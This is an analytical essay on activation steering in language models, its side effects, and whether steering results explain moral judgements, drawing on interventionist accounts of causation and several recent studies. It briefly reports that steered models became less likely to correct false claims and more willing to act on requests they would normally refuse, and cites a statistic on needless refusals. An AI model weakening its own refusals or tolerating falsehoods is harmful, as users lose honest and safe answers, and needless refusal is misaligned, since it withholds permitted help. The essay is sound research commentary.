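# Side effects of activation steering and the explanation of moral behaviour in language models

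## What a steering experiment does and what explaining a judgement would require

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal states while it runs. The experimenter adds a vector, a list of numbers, to those states without changing the prompt or the trained model. Researchers have used the technique to make models more truthful, less prone to flattery or more likely to refuse a request. Some steer a model towards concern for others, for example, or towards Kantian reasoning, and look at how its moral answers change.

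Steering often changes the model's answers. It also tends to change other things, such as the quality of the prose or how readily the model corrects a false statement, and these unplanned changes are called side effects. It is less clear how much any of this reveals about the moral behaviour of an unsteered model. A shift in the answers might help explain why the model answers as it does, or it might show only that an outside intervention can change them.

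### Hidden states, layers and the residual stream

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes each token position as having its own running record, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes a result and adds it to the stream. The attention mechanism in each layer also carries information from one position to another. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

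A hidden state is the content of the stream at one layer and one position. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers, and each hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. Later layers read what earlier layers wrote to the stream, so a change at layer 14 can affect everything the model computes from there on. Steering also relies on a working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, that a high-level concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of hidden states. If this is right, moving a hidden state along that direction strengthens the concept.

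### Building a steering vector and adding it

A common way to build a steering vector is to subtract one average hidden state from another. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used this method to build vectors for the moral foundations, the concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) into which one psychological theory divides morality. They assembled about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, and a further set about breaches of mere social convention. They ran the model on every scenario and recorded the hidden state at the last token in each layer. To get a care vector for a given layer, they subtracted the average state for a contrasting set from the average state for the care scenarios, then scaled the result to length one.

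With two numbers per hidden state instead of 4,096, the arithmetic fits on a line. Suppose the care scenarios average (5, 3) and the contrasting scenarios average (2, −1). The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the steering vector v is (0.6, 0.8). Steering replaces a hidden state h with

h' = h + αv

where α sets the size and the sign of the push. With α = 2, a state of (10, 0) becomes (11.2, 1.6). A negative α pushes the other way, away from care.

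Averaging removes random variation between scenarios but keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, including any the experimenter did not intend. Yu and colleagues therefore checked that their sets had similar sentence lengths and that the moral scenarios were not uniformly gloomier than the conventional ones.

Other experiments apply the same subtraction to different contrasts. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, give the model a character, Alex, who has received an accidental credit of €30 and must decide how much to return. The decision stays the same while Alex's past conduct varies, and their vector is the average state after a morally good past minus the average state after a neutral one. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, vary the instruction. One version asks for a decision with reasons, and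 the other asks for the same under a named ethical framework, which it defines. The experiments also add the vector at different positions. Yu and colleagues add it only at the last position of the prompt, La Cava and Tagarelli at every prompt position, and Xu and Sun at the last prompt position and at each token the model then writes.

### Why the dose needs a scale

The value of α means little by itself, because the typical length of a hidden state differs between models by orders of magnitude and grows with depth inside a single model. Suppose hidden states typically have length 10 in one model and 200 in another. An α of 2 then adds a vector 20% as long as the hidden state in the first model and 1% as long in the second. If the added vector is perpendicular to the hidden state, it rotates the state by about 11 degrees in the first model and about half a degree in the second. An experimenter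 who saw a large moral shift in the first model and none in the second could not tell whether the models themselves differ or the first was only steered more strongly.

The remedy is to state the dose as a share of the normal length:

ρ = α / r̄

where r̄ is the average length of a hidden state at the layer in question. A dose of ρ = 0.1 then means α = 1 in the first model and α = 20 in the second. Yu and colleagues measured r̄ on 10,000 web documents before any steering and used doses from −0.20 to +0.20. They chose the limit by watching for general damage. Across the eleven models they checked, a dose of 0.20 in either direction cost at most 2.25 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while at 0.40 the loss reached 5.2 points in one model.

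La Cava and Tagarelli scale in much the same way and tested their candidate vectors at 5% and 10% of the typical length. Xu and Sun instead scale by the length of the difference between the two averages before normalising it to length one. Xu and Sun's "twice the natural norm" and Yu and colleagues' "20%" are therefore in different units and can't be compared without conversion. Testing several doses gives a dose-response curve, and how to interpret that curve is a separate question.

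### Readouts

A steering experiment also needs a readout, a measurement of what the model does with and without the vector. Researchers use three kinds, which do not always give the same result.

Yu and colleagues gave their models a questionnaire written for people, the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with answers from 1 to 5. They computed the expected rating from the probabilities the model assigned to the five answer tokens, rather than having it write an answer. If the probabilities for 1 to 5 are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 3.5. If steering moves 0.1 of the probability from answer 2 to answer 5, the score rises to 3.8, although 4 remains the likeliest answer. The method is therefore sensitive and exactly repeatable, but a score can rise with no change in the answer a user would see. Agreement with general statements about loyalty, for example, also doesn't show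 whether loyalty would decide a concrete case.

Work on emotions shows that a steered model's questionnaire answers can differ widely from its conduct. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, added emotion vectors at all layers of Llama-3.1-8B. With one such vector, about 73% of the model's open-ended answers expressed the intended emotion, but when the same steered model had to pick its current emotion from a list, it picked the intended one less than 2% of the time. Whether the steering appeared to work therefore depended on the measure.

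Forced choices come closer to a verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives the model a scenario that tests a rule such as "Do not kill" and two possible actions, one of which breaks the rule. La Cava and Tagarelli offer three options, such as Alex returning all, half or none of the €30. They read the choice from the probabilities of the three answer labels, and rotate the labels across the options so that any bias toward a particular label cancels out. A choice cannot show the reason behind it. As Xu and Sun point out, a Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception treats a person merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would reduce overall welfare. Fixed options also exclude answers that a thoughtful respondent might prefer, such as asking for more facts.

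Free text does contain reasons, but a grader, usually a second language model, has to score them. Xu and Sun's grader awards 0, 1 or 2 points each for the moral standard an answer uses, its application to the situation and its support for the conclusion. The score for a framework is the total divided by six. Xu and Sun say these scores measure the reasoning expressed in the answer, not the model's internal reasoning or the verdict it reaches where the frameworks conflict. The scores also depend on the grader. A second grader, from a different model family, agreed only weakly with the first on how Kantian an answer was.

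### Side effects

Whatever an experiment measures, the steering vector rarely changes only that. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had a judge model rate the output on 67 behaviours, from concision to the handling of risky requests. Steering one behaviour also changed about 22 to 33 others. The typical side effect was modest, 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but random vectors shifted the ratings by only about 0.007. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, most of them forms of steering, and found that both the intended effect and the side effects generally grow as the intervention gets stronger.

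Four kinds of side effect matter in moral experiments. Loss of fluency is the most visible. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues raised the strength of their emotion vector from 0.55 to 0.80, the share of answers with the intended emotion rose from 73% to 92%, but fluency fell from 4.5 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. They treat such losses of fluency as failures of the method and drop any setting with a fluency score below 4.

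Steering can make a model less honest while its prose stays readable. In the same experiments, models steered towards joy or anger became less likely to correct a false claim in the question they were answering. Steering towards joy also made the model more willing to act on requests it would normally refuse.

Steering can also change judgements that have no obvious connection to its target. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to make fewer things up, and the models' political answers shifted, by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which steers models towards honesty, has a simple check for such side effects. It includes questions such as whether to choose blue or red as a favourite colour, on the view that a well-aimed honesty vector should not change those answers.

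A side effect can also distort the measurement. A grader may give moral reasoning a lower mark because the prose is too garbled to follow, and a model that refuses less will answer dilemmas it used to decline, which changes the set of answers being compared.

### Three claims about one result

In the case of Alex's €30, La Cava and Tagarelli used prompts in which Alex has a neutral past and added their vector. The sign of the dose determined which way the model's choices moved, and larger doses moved them further. This positive result might support three different claims, which are easy to confuse.

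One claim is that adding the vector changes the model's verdict. An experiment can settle this claim, called causal efficacy, fairly directly by comparing the steered model's verdict with its verdicts on the same prompt with no vector and with a random vector of the same length. The random vector tests whether any disturbance of that size would change the verdict.

A stronger claim is that the concept the vector is named after, here Alex's moral record, changes the verdict. But the name only describes how somebody built the vector. Xu and Sun illustrate this with their own instructions. A prompt to reason as a Kantian differs from a neutral prompt in at least two ways, because it asks for an ethical framework and because that framework is Kant's. The subtraction picks up both differences. Similarly, a good moral past might also make Alex seem likeable or fortunate. La Cava and Tagarelli tested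 this with a second vector, built from pasts that were favourable in non-moral ways, and it had a weaker effect. That is evidence for the moral reading, though it tests only one of several alternative explanations.

The third claim is that the concept explains why the model judges as it does when nobody is steering it. Neither of the other claims implies this. Aspirin relieves headaches, but headaches aren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Similarly, a vector could push a model towards returning the money even if the unsteered model reaches that choice through a different process. Supporting the claim requires evidence that, without steering, the model's hidden states vary along the vector's direction from case to case, and that its verdicts depend on this variation.

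La Cava and Tagarelli have some evidence on the first part, since new histories that played no role in building the vector also separated along it. Separation alone would not be enough. Millière and Buckner compare this kind of finding to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could read the word off the ripples, but the pond would still make no use of it. Interventions such as steering help because they test whether changing the information changes the output. Yet Millière and Buckner hold that showing a concept to be both present and causally active still falls short of understanding a model as one understands a computer program, by following the steps from input to output.

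### What an explanation has to answer

How much more an explanation needs depends on the account of explanation, and the one that fits steering most naturally is interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward (1997) helped to develop. On this account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed. An explanation must not only name a cause but also show how the outcome would have changed under different conditions, so that we can answer a range of what Woodward calls "what if things had been different" questions. In his example from physics, a derivation of the strength of an electric field also shows what the strength would have been under other conditions.

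Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, applies this idea to minds, arguing that scientific psychology explains behaviour by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had changed various factors, including psychological states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* treats interventionism as one of three main causal accounts. Mechanists, who defend another, would ask for the parts of the system and how they work together. Interventionism also requires that the intervention affect the outcome only through the variable it targets. Causal relations can still differ in specificity, which Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, connects with how closely a relation approaches the ideal of one cause with one effect.

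Applied to a language model, the account gives a fairly concrete meaning to explanatory adequacy, which is how well a causal claim explains why the model judges as it does and how it would judge in other conditions. A steering result on Alex's choice shows what the model would have chosen if someone had added this vector at this layer and dose. People who want to understand the model's moral behaviour mostly want to know what it would have chosen if Alex had once stolen from a friend, if the credit had been €3,000, or if the bank had already noticed the mistake. The steering result bears on those questions to the extent that such changes in the story move the model's hidden states along the same direction and thereby change its verdict.

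## The view that predictable steering explains moral judgements

The most optimistic reading of steering experiments is that predictable steering explains moral judgements. On this view, if adding a vector raises a moral score, subtracting it lowers the score, the change is proportional to the steering strength, and the model stays as capable as before, then the vector must correspond to part of what produces the model's moral answers. Yu and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They asked whether a model that answers moral questions much as people do has an organised representation of moral concerns or only reproduces moral phrases from its training data. They conclude that the moral foundations exist inside the models as distinct directions, and that interventions on these directions "can directly and predictably modulate moral behavior".

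### Fourteen models and five foundations

The experiment covers seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each comes in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned model trained further to follow requests. The resulting 14 models and five foundations make 70 pairs of model and foundation.

For the main experiment, Yu and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for breaches of social convention from the average for each foundation, so the care vector represents care as distinct from social convention. The moral scenarios describe people behaving badly. In one care scenario, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. A language model wrote most of the scenarios, modelling them on a published set. When 39 people rated a mixture of published and new scenarios, they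 judged the two groups about equally wrong (3.45 and 3.31 on a five-point scale).

The experimenters measured the effects of steering with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. For each foundation and layer, they steered at seven strengths between −0.20 and +0.20 times the normal hidden-state length and fitted a straight line to the scores. A pair of model and foundation passed if, in at least one layer, the line sloped upwards, accounted for at least 90% of the variation and had a p-value of 0.05 or less. Of the 70 pairs, 68 passed, though passing was easier because only one layer had to meet these criteria. The two failures were care and authority in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

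The slopes differed considerably between foundations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each unit of α added 0.239 points to the care score, 0.191 to fairness and 0.187 to sanctity, but only 0.081 to loyalty and 0.041 to authority. At α = 2, care would therefore rise by almost half a point on a five-point scale, and authority by less than a tenth of a point. Yu and colleagues call this resistance to steering "alignment inertia". They suspect that instruction tuning rewards obedience and helpfulness so heavily that authority and loyalty become hard to distinguish from ordinary social norms, so subtracting the norms removes most of the signal for these two foundations.

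### Why predictability might amount to explanation

The case for this view rests partly on the fact that reversing the sign of the steering dose reverses the change in score. Damage to a model usually moves a score the same way whatever the sign. If a model's answers are becoming random, its ratings drift towards the middle of the scale at both +0.20 and −0.20, and the plot of score against dose bends into a hill or a valley. Damage is therefore unlikely to produce a straight line through the unsteered score.

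The difference between the scenarios and the questionnaire also supports this view. The care vector came from descriptions of cruelty, yet adding it made the model agree more with statements in favour of care. A vector that only made the model crueller, or made cruel words more likely, would not obviously do that. The natural explanation is that the model uses something related to care both when it reads about a humiliated student and when it rates a general principle.

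Some evidence also comes from unsteered models. Yu and colleagues took Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation, ran them through the models and measured how far each hidden state lay along each vector. Posts with a given label mostly scored higher on the matching vector than posts without it, and the separation was largest in the last few layers. None of these posts were used to build the vectors. So the vectors track moral content in ordinary writing, as well as changing moral answers when used for steering.

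An interventionist should find this view attractive. A reliable slope shows that the vector matters and also lets us predict the score at untested doses, which is a modest way of answering "what if things had been different". General damage to the models seems an unlikely cause, because the same doses only slightly lowered their scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. The largest drop, 2.25 percentage points in the base version of Mistral-7B, amounts to 45 more wrong answers out of 2,000.

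### Steering along sparse features

A vector built from averages may mix several things, so Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the components of theirs using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary. The dictionaries here held about 131,000 features, with 64 active for any one token. A feature often responds to a recognisable kind of text. For example, one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is most active on graphic descriptions of suffering.

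For each foundation, Yu and colleagues picked the ten features closest in direction to the steering vector, added them together and steered along the sum. Across four models, this gave a larger slope than the original vector in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and foundation. The gains were greatest where the original vector had been weak. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the authority slope rose from 0.041 to 0.234 and the loyalty slope from 0.081 to 0.301. They infer that instruction tuning has suppressed these concerns but not erased them.

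However, the combined features also lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MMLU score by about 3.4 points at both ends of the dose range, while the original vector lowered it by at most 0.6. Some of the extra movement in the moral scores may come from a stronger disturbance of the model overall, so the larger slope is weaker evidence than it seems.

It is also unclear what the features represent. A language model labelled them from the texts that activated them most, and people checked the labels. The features labelled "authority" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include one for polite, expert-sounding answers and another for mentions of assistants and their job titles. No feature could be confidently labelled "loyalty", although steering along the ten features chosen for loyalty more than tripled the loyalty slope. Yu and colleagues attribute the lack of a label to their limited sample of 50,000 web documents,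 and they may be right. But until someone finds texts about loyalty that strongly activate these features, the result shows only that the features affect the loyalty score, and it remains unclear whether they have anything to do with loyalty.

### Transfer to a second questionnaire

A shift on a single questionnaire has several simple explanations. The vector might make the model favour high numbers or agree with whatever statement it reads, or the shift might depend on a quirk in the wording of the items. A second questionnaire with different items, based on a different theory, makes these explanations less plausible, especially if the theory predicts that some scores will fall while others rise, since a general tendency to agree cannot produce both.

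Yu and colleagues used a 21-item questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Research suggests that people who put care and fairness first also tend to value universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and benevolence, while people who stress loyalty, authority and sanctity tend to value tradition and conformity. Steering towards care should therefore raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. The scoring subtracts the respondent's average rating, which removes any uniform rise in ratings.

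This test needed a new vector because the foundation-versus-convention vectors do not run from one group of values to the other. The experimenters made it by subtracting the average state for authority scenarios from the average for care scenarios. They chose the layer by its effect on the moral questionnaire and kept it fixed, so they did not tune the intervention to the values questionnaire. They also asked the models to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, where steering towards care should lower the number.

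| Model | Value scores that moved as predicted (of 6) | Political ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, base and instruction-tuned | 6 in each | not as predicted in any |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, base | 6 in each | as predicted |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 6 | as predicted |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, instruction-tuned | 5 in each | no movement |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 3 | no movement |
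| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruction-tuned | 2 | wrong direction |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base | 1 | wrong direction |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0 | wrong direction |

The transfer result is encouraging but not decisive. Across the 14 models, 64 of the 84 value scores (76%) moved in the predicted direction, where chance would give about half. But the 84 scores are far from independent. Two of the six scores for each model are composites, and one of these is the average of universalism and benevolence. Leaving out both composites gives 43 of 56, which is nearly the same rate. The table shows that the four remaining scores also tend to move as predicted, or fail to, together within a model, so it is fairer to count models. In 10 of the 14 models, more than half the scores moved as predicted. Fourteen coin tosses would give at least 10 heads about 9% of the time. This comparison is crude, and it ignores that every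 score moved as predicted in eight models and none did in only one.

Counting signs also hides how small some of the movements are. The rise in universalism counts as a success in the base versions of both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, but the fitted lines imply that at the largest dose it is about 0.18 points on a six-point scale in the Qwen model and 0.003 in the Llama model.

Political ideology moved as predicted in only four models. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single item is noisy and that training on human feedback teaches instruction-tuned models not to describe their own politics. The second suggestion fits the four instruction-tuned models whose answer did not move at all, but it does not explain why the answer also did not move as predicted in four of the seven base models, which have had no such training. In all four, steering towards care made the answer more conservative.

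Yu and colleagues also point out that the failures on the values questionnaire cluster in models that were already hard to steer. If a vector barely works on the original questionnaire, nobody should expect it to work on another. That is a reasonable defence, but the base version of Mistral-7B passed the linear-response filter for all five foundations, and then every transfer prediction for it was wrong. Passing the filter must therefore be a weak sign that a vector has captured a moral concern, which makes the figure of 68 out of 70 much less convincing.

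### The foundations that went unscored

The main steering result has a more basic gap, because the technical appendix reports each vector's effect on the moral questionnaire only for the "matched dimension". For example, it reports how the care vector affected the care score, but not how it affected the loyalty score.

If the care vector raises the care score by 0.4 points and the other four scores by 0.02, it seems to affect care specifically. If it raises all five by 0.4, it might affect moral seriousness in general, or readiness to agree, since the moral questionnaire's scores, unlike those of the values questionnaire, are not adjusted for the average rating. The published number would be 0.4 in both cases. Some overlap is likely because all five vectors are computed by subtracting the same set of conventional scenarios, so they may share a component that marks a situation as moral.

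Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, scored all five foundations while steering with a single vector and found that the effects spread beyond its target. Their loyalty vector raised the loyalty score of Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36. Authority rose by 8.4 points and purity (another name for sanctity) by 5.9, while care and fairness each fell by almost 8. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores shrank from 12.6 points to 3.7. The rise in loyalty was therefore part of a flattening of the whole moral profile, though anyone who looked only at the loyalty score would have judged the steering a success.

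Yu and colleagues could fairly reply that this experiment was much rougher than theirs. Andersen and Dichas built their vector from one pair of sentences, used the same layer in every model and chose the steering strength by testing a different model. When they reversed the vector, the loyalty score rose again, by 1.0 point, instead of falling. Yu's vectors come from hundreds of scenarios, and reversing them does reverse their effect. It would be wrong to assume that they also flatten the profile, but the matched scores alone can't rule out that they move several foundations together.

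Side effects are a particular concern in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues measured a distance of 0.007 between loyalty and authority and 0.041 between fairness and authority, compared with 2.524 between loyalty and sanctity. If the model hardly distinguishes loyalty from authority, a loyalty vector would probably affect authority too.

A steering effect can be reliable and still have little to do with morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested a direction that represents whether something is a moral matter. When the models had to complete a sentence saying what something "is a matter of", adding the direction raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points in all 14 models tested. But when the models had to evaluate something, adding the same direction lowered their evaluations of moral, non-moral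 normative and purely descriptive items, with no consistent extra effect on the moral ones. This is most likely because the direction carried the negative tone of the moral material.

Yu and colleagues' best reply is probably the transfer test. In that test, they chose the layer by the difference between the care and authority scores, and the values questionnaire required some scores to rise while others fell. A vector that raised every score equally would fail on both counts. The result is evidence against a pure tendency to agree, at least in the models where transfer worked. But it concerns only the care-minus-authority vector, so it cannot establish that the five original vectors are distinct. Xu and Sun's competing-target test, which compares a vector with one built in the same way for a rival target, shows that vectors can pass reliability checks on their own target and still lack specificity.

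### Damage that the scores could not show

Yu and colleagues scored the model's answer probabilities, not its written answers. Their method would therefore have returned a score between 1 and 5 even if steering had made the model refuse to answer or reply in broken sentences.

Digit probabilities can produce a plausible moral profile even when a model doesn't answer with a digit. Two of the Norwegian-specialised models that Andersen and Dichas tested wrote short passages of prose when asked for a digit. Their digit probabilities still gave moral profiles close to the human average, although neither model passed an attention check based on two control questions. A scoring method that considers only the permitted answers also counts refusals as answers. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which studies needless refusals, Llama3-8B refused about 55% of the time on a task about offensive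 language when the prompt did not force an answer.

The method has more in its favour than sensitivity, because ratings of this kind seem to depend on internal states. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered models while they rated themselves on concepts such as wellbeing, and the ratings moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. But the steering continued while the models gave their ratings, so the experiment could not distinguish a change in the state being rated from a change in how the models answered. The moral questionnaire has the same ambiguity, because the vector acts at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer.

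The MMLU check gave an informative result for only ten of the 14 models. Three large base models had no MMLU test with the original vectors. A fourth model, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered 26.45% of the questions correctly without steering, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Its score could hardly have fallen further, so the check could not have revealed damage in that model. The base version scored 76.25% in a companion test, which suggests that the low score came from reading the answer from letter probabilities rather than from a lack of knowledge. The check also used a single layer per model, whereas the moral experiments chose a layer for each foundation, so it may not cover every intervention whose effect the paper reports.

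Even without the Qwen3 model, Yu and colleagues have ten models in which moderate doses did little harm to factual knowledge. They acknowledge that they did not comprehensively measure side effects such as changes in refusals, bias or toxicity. Factual knowledge is also rather distant from the moral behaviour that the steering targets. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested its steered model on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement, as well as on MMLU and a test of linguistic reasoning. A vector for personal relationships left accuracy on ETHICS high at every dose, but vectors for consequences and for emotion lowered it at the larger doses. Some moral vectors therefore interfere with moral judgements outside their target.

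### The claim that survives

The claim of causal efficacy still holds in most of the models after these objections. Vectors built from short scenes of wrongdoing steadily raise and lower the matching questionnaire scores across several model families, which would be a strange coincidence if the models' answers did not depend on anything in those directions. The case would be stronger if the steering experiment had included random vectors of the same length as a control. In eight models the claim extends further, because the contrast between care and authority also shifts related values in the pattern found in people.

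The scores needed to test the stronger claim, that each vector isolates its own moral foundation, are missing. This gap would be easy to fill, because the models have already answered the whole questionnaire or could easily do so. A five-by-five table for each model, with a row for each vector and a column for each foundation, would show whether the largest numbers fall on the diagonal.

The paper's own results pose a harder problem for the claim to have explained the models' ordinary judgements. That claim requires the direction to vary with moral content when nobody is steering, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the fairness vector barely separates Reddit posts about fairness from other posts, and at some layers it ranks them the wrong way round. Yet steering along fairness vectors built in the same way moves the fairness score almost as strongly as the care vector moves care. Yu and colleagues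 take the poor separation as a sign that fairness is entangled with social norms in this model. If so, an experimenter can use the vector to change the model's fairness score substantially but can learn little from it about how the model responds to fairness in the texts it reads.

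## The view that only specific steering explains

A stricter view than the last one holds that steering explains moral behaviour only if it is specific, meaning that the vector changes the concept it is named after and nothing else that affects the answer. A fairness vector that reliably raises the fairness score might work through fairness, through a general readiness to moralise, or through both. Until the experimenter has told these possibilities apart, the rise explains nothing, on this view, about how the model treats fairness. The case for it comes partly from the philosophy of causation and partly from an experiment by Xu and Sun, who built vectors for two rival moral theories and found that the vectors had almost the same effect.

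### What counts as an intervention

Changing X and seeing Y change does not always show that X causes Y, because the intervention may have affected Y by another route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of an experimenter who persuades patients to take an ineffective drug. They recover, but only because of the placebo effect of being treated.

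Woodward excludes such cases by setting four conditions on an intervention. If changing X is to show whether X causes Y, then:

1. The intervention alone must fix the value of X, overriding whatever usually determines it.
2. The intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that brings the intervention about may affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. The intervention must leave every other cause of Y as it was, except for causes on the route from X to Y.

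In a steering experiment, X might be the model's use of Kantian reasoning and Y the answer it gives. The third condition is easy to meet, because the experimenter can choose the dose without looking at the scenario. Ordinary steering breaks the first condition, because adding a vector shifts the hidden state without setting it to a fixed value. For example, two scenarios that put the state at 3 and −1 along the vector end up at 5 and 1 after a dose of 2. This is not a serious problem, because the experimenter still learns what a shift of 2 does.

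The second and fourth conditions are much harder to meet. A vector built by subtraction also carries unintended differences between the prompts, and any of them may affect the answer. Xu and Sun call steering with such a vector a fat-handed intervention, one that changes the intended variable together with another variable that affects the outcome. They take the idea from Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, which discusses a mimosa that folds its leaves when touched. The touch also makes cells in the plant release potassium ions. Because the touch causes both changes, it can't show whether the folding affects the cells.

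The mimosa also raises a difficulty for the strict view. The folding consists of what the plant's parts do, so no one could change it without changing what some part does. As Baumgartner and Gebharter report, Woodward later relaxed his conditions for variables that depend on each other in this non-causal way. Moral theories have a similar structure, since applying Kant's theory is one way of applying a theory. A vector cannot make an answer more Kantian without making it more theoretical in that respect, and counting this as a side effect would be unfair. Comparing a Kantian vector with a utilitarian one avoids this problem, because both should make the answer more theoretical.

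### Two senses of specificity

Causes that meet these conditions can still be more or less specific, and Woodward uses the word in two senses. One is fine-grained influence, in which many values of the cause correspond to many values of the effect. A radio's tuning dial has fine-grained influence on what you hear, while its power switch has very little. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, quotes the full definition and points out that a cause is more specific in this sense the more states it can bring about and the closer the relation is to one-to-one. For example, cutting and rejoining a gene's transcript in different ways may produce several hundred proteins, but altering the gene's sequence could produce vastly more.

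Biologists draw a related distinction between instructive and permissive causes. Calcott (2017) tries to clarify it using Woodward's idea in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*. For example, the mere presence of a protein can trigger the growth of an entire body part without determining its details, which makes the protein a permissive cause.

The second sense is the ideal of one cause with one effect. In an example from John Locke, pounding an almond into paste changes its colour. But pounding also changes so many of the almond's other properties that it would be a poor way to find out what the colour does.

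A steering vector can be specific in the sense that it has fine-grained influence on a trait, without being specific to that trait. Yu and colleagues' care vector has fairly fine-grained influence, because each dose gives a different care score. But this doesn't show that the vector affects only care, since a volume knob wired to five loudspeakers also has fine control over each of them.

Woodward discusses two further features of causal relations. Stability is the extent to which a relation holds when background conditions change, such as the wording of a dilemma. Proportionality concerns how specifically the cause is described. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked a target because the target was scarlet. Likewise, if a vector for any moral theory would have changed an answer in the same way, it is misleading to say that the Kantian vector changed the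 answer because it was Kantian.

Weber objects that fine-grained influence is too easy to find if we allow every conceivable intervention. Repeatedly swapping the molecules that carry amino acids during protein synthesis could in principle make almost any protein from one unchanged gene, yet nobody thinks those molecules specify the protein. Weber therefore considers only biologically normal interventions, which natural processes could bring about and the organism would survive. Steering research could use a similar limit. If a dose pushes hidden states far beyond anything a prompt produces, a precise response may reveal little about how the model normally works.

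### Harmful and harmless side effects

A causal claim does not require the cause to have only one effect. Smoking causes many diseases, but this is no reason to doubt that it causes lung cancer. A side effect matters to a causal claim only if it also changes the readout.

Suppose researchers test an antidepressant with a questionnaire that includes questions about sleep. If the drug also turns patients' urine orange, that doesn't affect their scores, so it doesn't weaken the claim that the drug relieves depression. But if the drug makes patients drowsy, they may sleep longer and score better without being any less depressed.

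Only some side effects of steering change the score being measured. If an honesty vector also changes a model's favourite colour, that change probably does not affect its honesty score. A care vector that makes the model agree with whatever it reads will raise the care score directly, because the questionnaire measures agreement. Whether a side effect changes the score can also depend on the readout. Clumsy prose may lower a grader's mark for a written argument, but it need not affect a score computed from the probabilities of five digits.

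Other changes are part of the effect under study. If greater concern for others leads a model to refuse to help with a cruel prank, the refusal is part of how that concern changes its behaviour. Woodward's fourth condition allows for such changes, and an experimenter who excluded every refusal from the analysis would remove some of the effect.

Counting side effects cannot show whether a causal claim is true. Ong and colleagues found 22 to 33 unintended changes for a typical vector. These might all be harmless, but a single harmful one would undermine the claim. Experimenters also cannot measure every possible side effect, and it is often easier to compare the vector with another that should produce the same unwanted changes.

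### Kantian and utilitarian vectors

Xu and Sun made such a comparison between Kantian deontology, in which the rightness of an act depends on the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, in which it depends on how much welfare results. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B). They took their dilemmas from two public collections and set aside 64 situations for building vectors.

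For each situation, they recorded the hidden state at layer 20 of 32 under a neutral instruction and under an instruction that defined one of the theories. They turned the differences into vectors by three methods: averaging them, finding their main direction, and training a classifier to tell the two sets of states apart. Doing this separately for two theories, two collections, two samples of situations and two instruction positions gave 48 vectors per model.

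A grader scored every answer for both theories on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers measured how much more the Kantian vector raised the Kantian score than the utilitarian vector did, and how much more the utilitarian vector raised the utilitarian score than the Kantian vector did. They call the average of these two differences the specificity of the pair. Suppose an unsteered model scores 0.50 on both theories. The Kantian vector gives a Kantian score of 0.60 and a utilitarian score of 0.58, while the utilitarian vector gives 0.57 and 0.59. The Kantian vector has raised the Kantian score by 0.10, but the specificity is only 0.02, the average of 0.03 (0.60 − 0.57) and 0.01 (0.59 − 0.58).

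Averaging the two differences also corrects for vectors of unequal strength. If the Kantian vector raises both scores by 0.10 and the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.06, the Kantian difference is 0.04 and the utilitarian difference is −0.04. The average is zero, which is correct because neither vector raises its own theory's score more than the other theory's.

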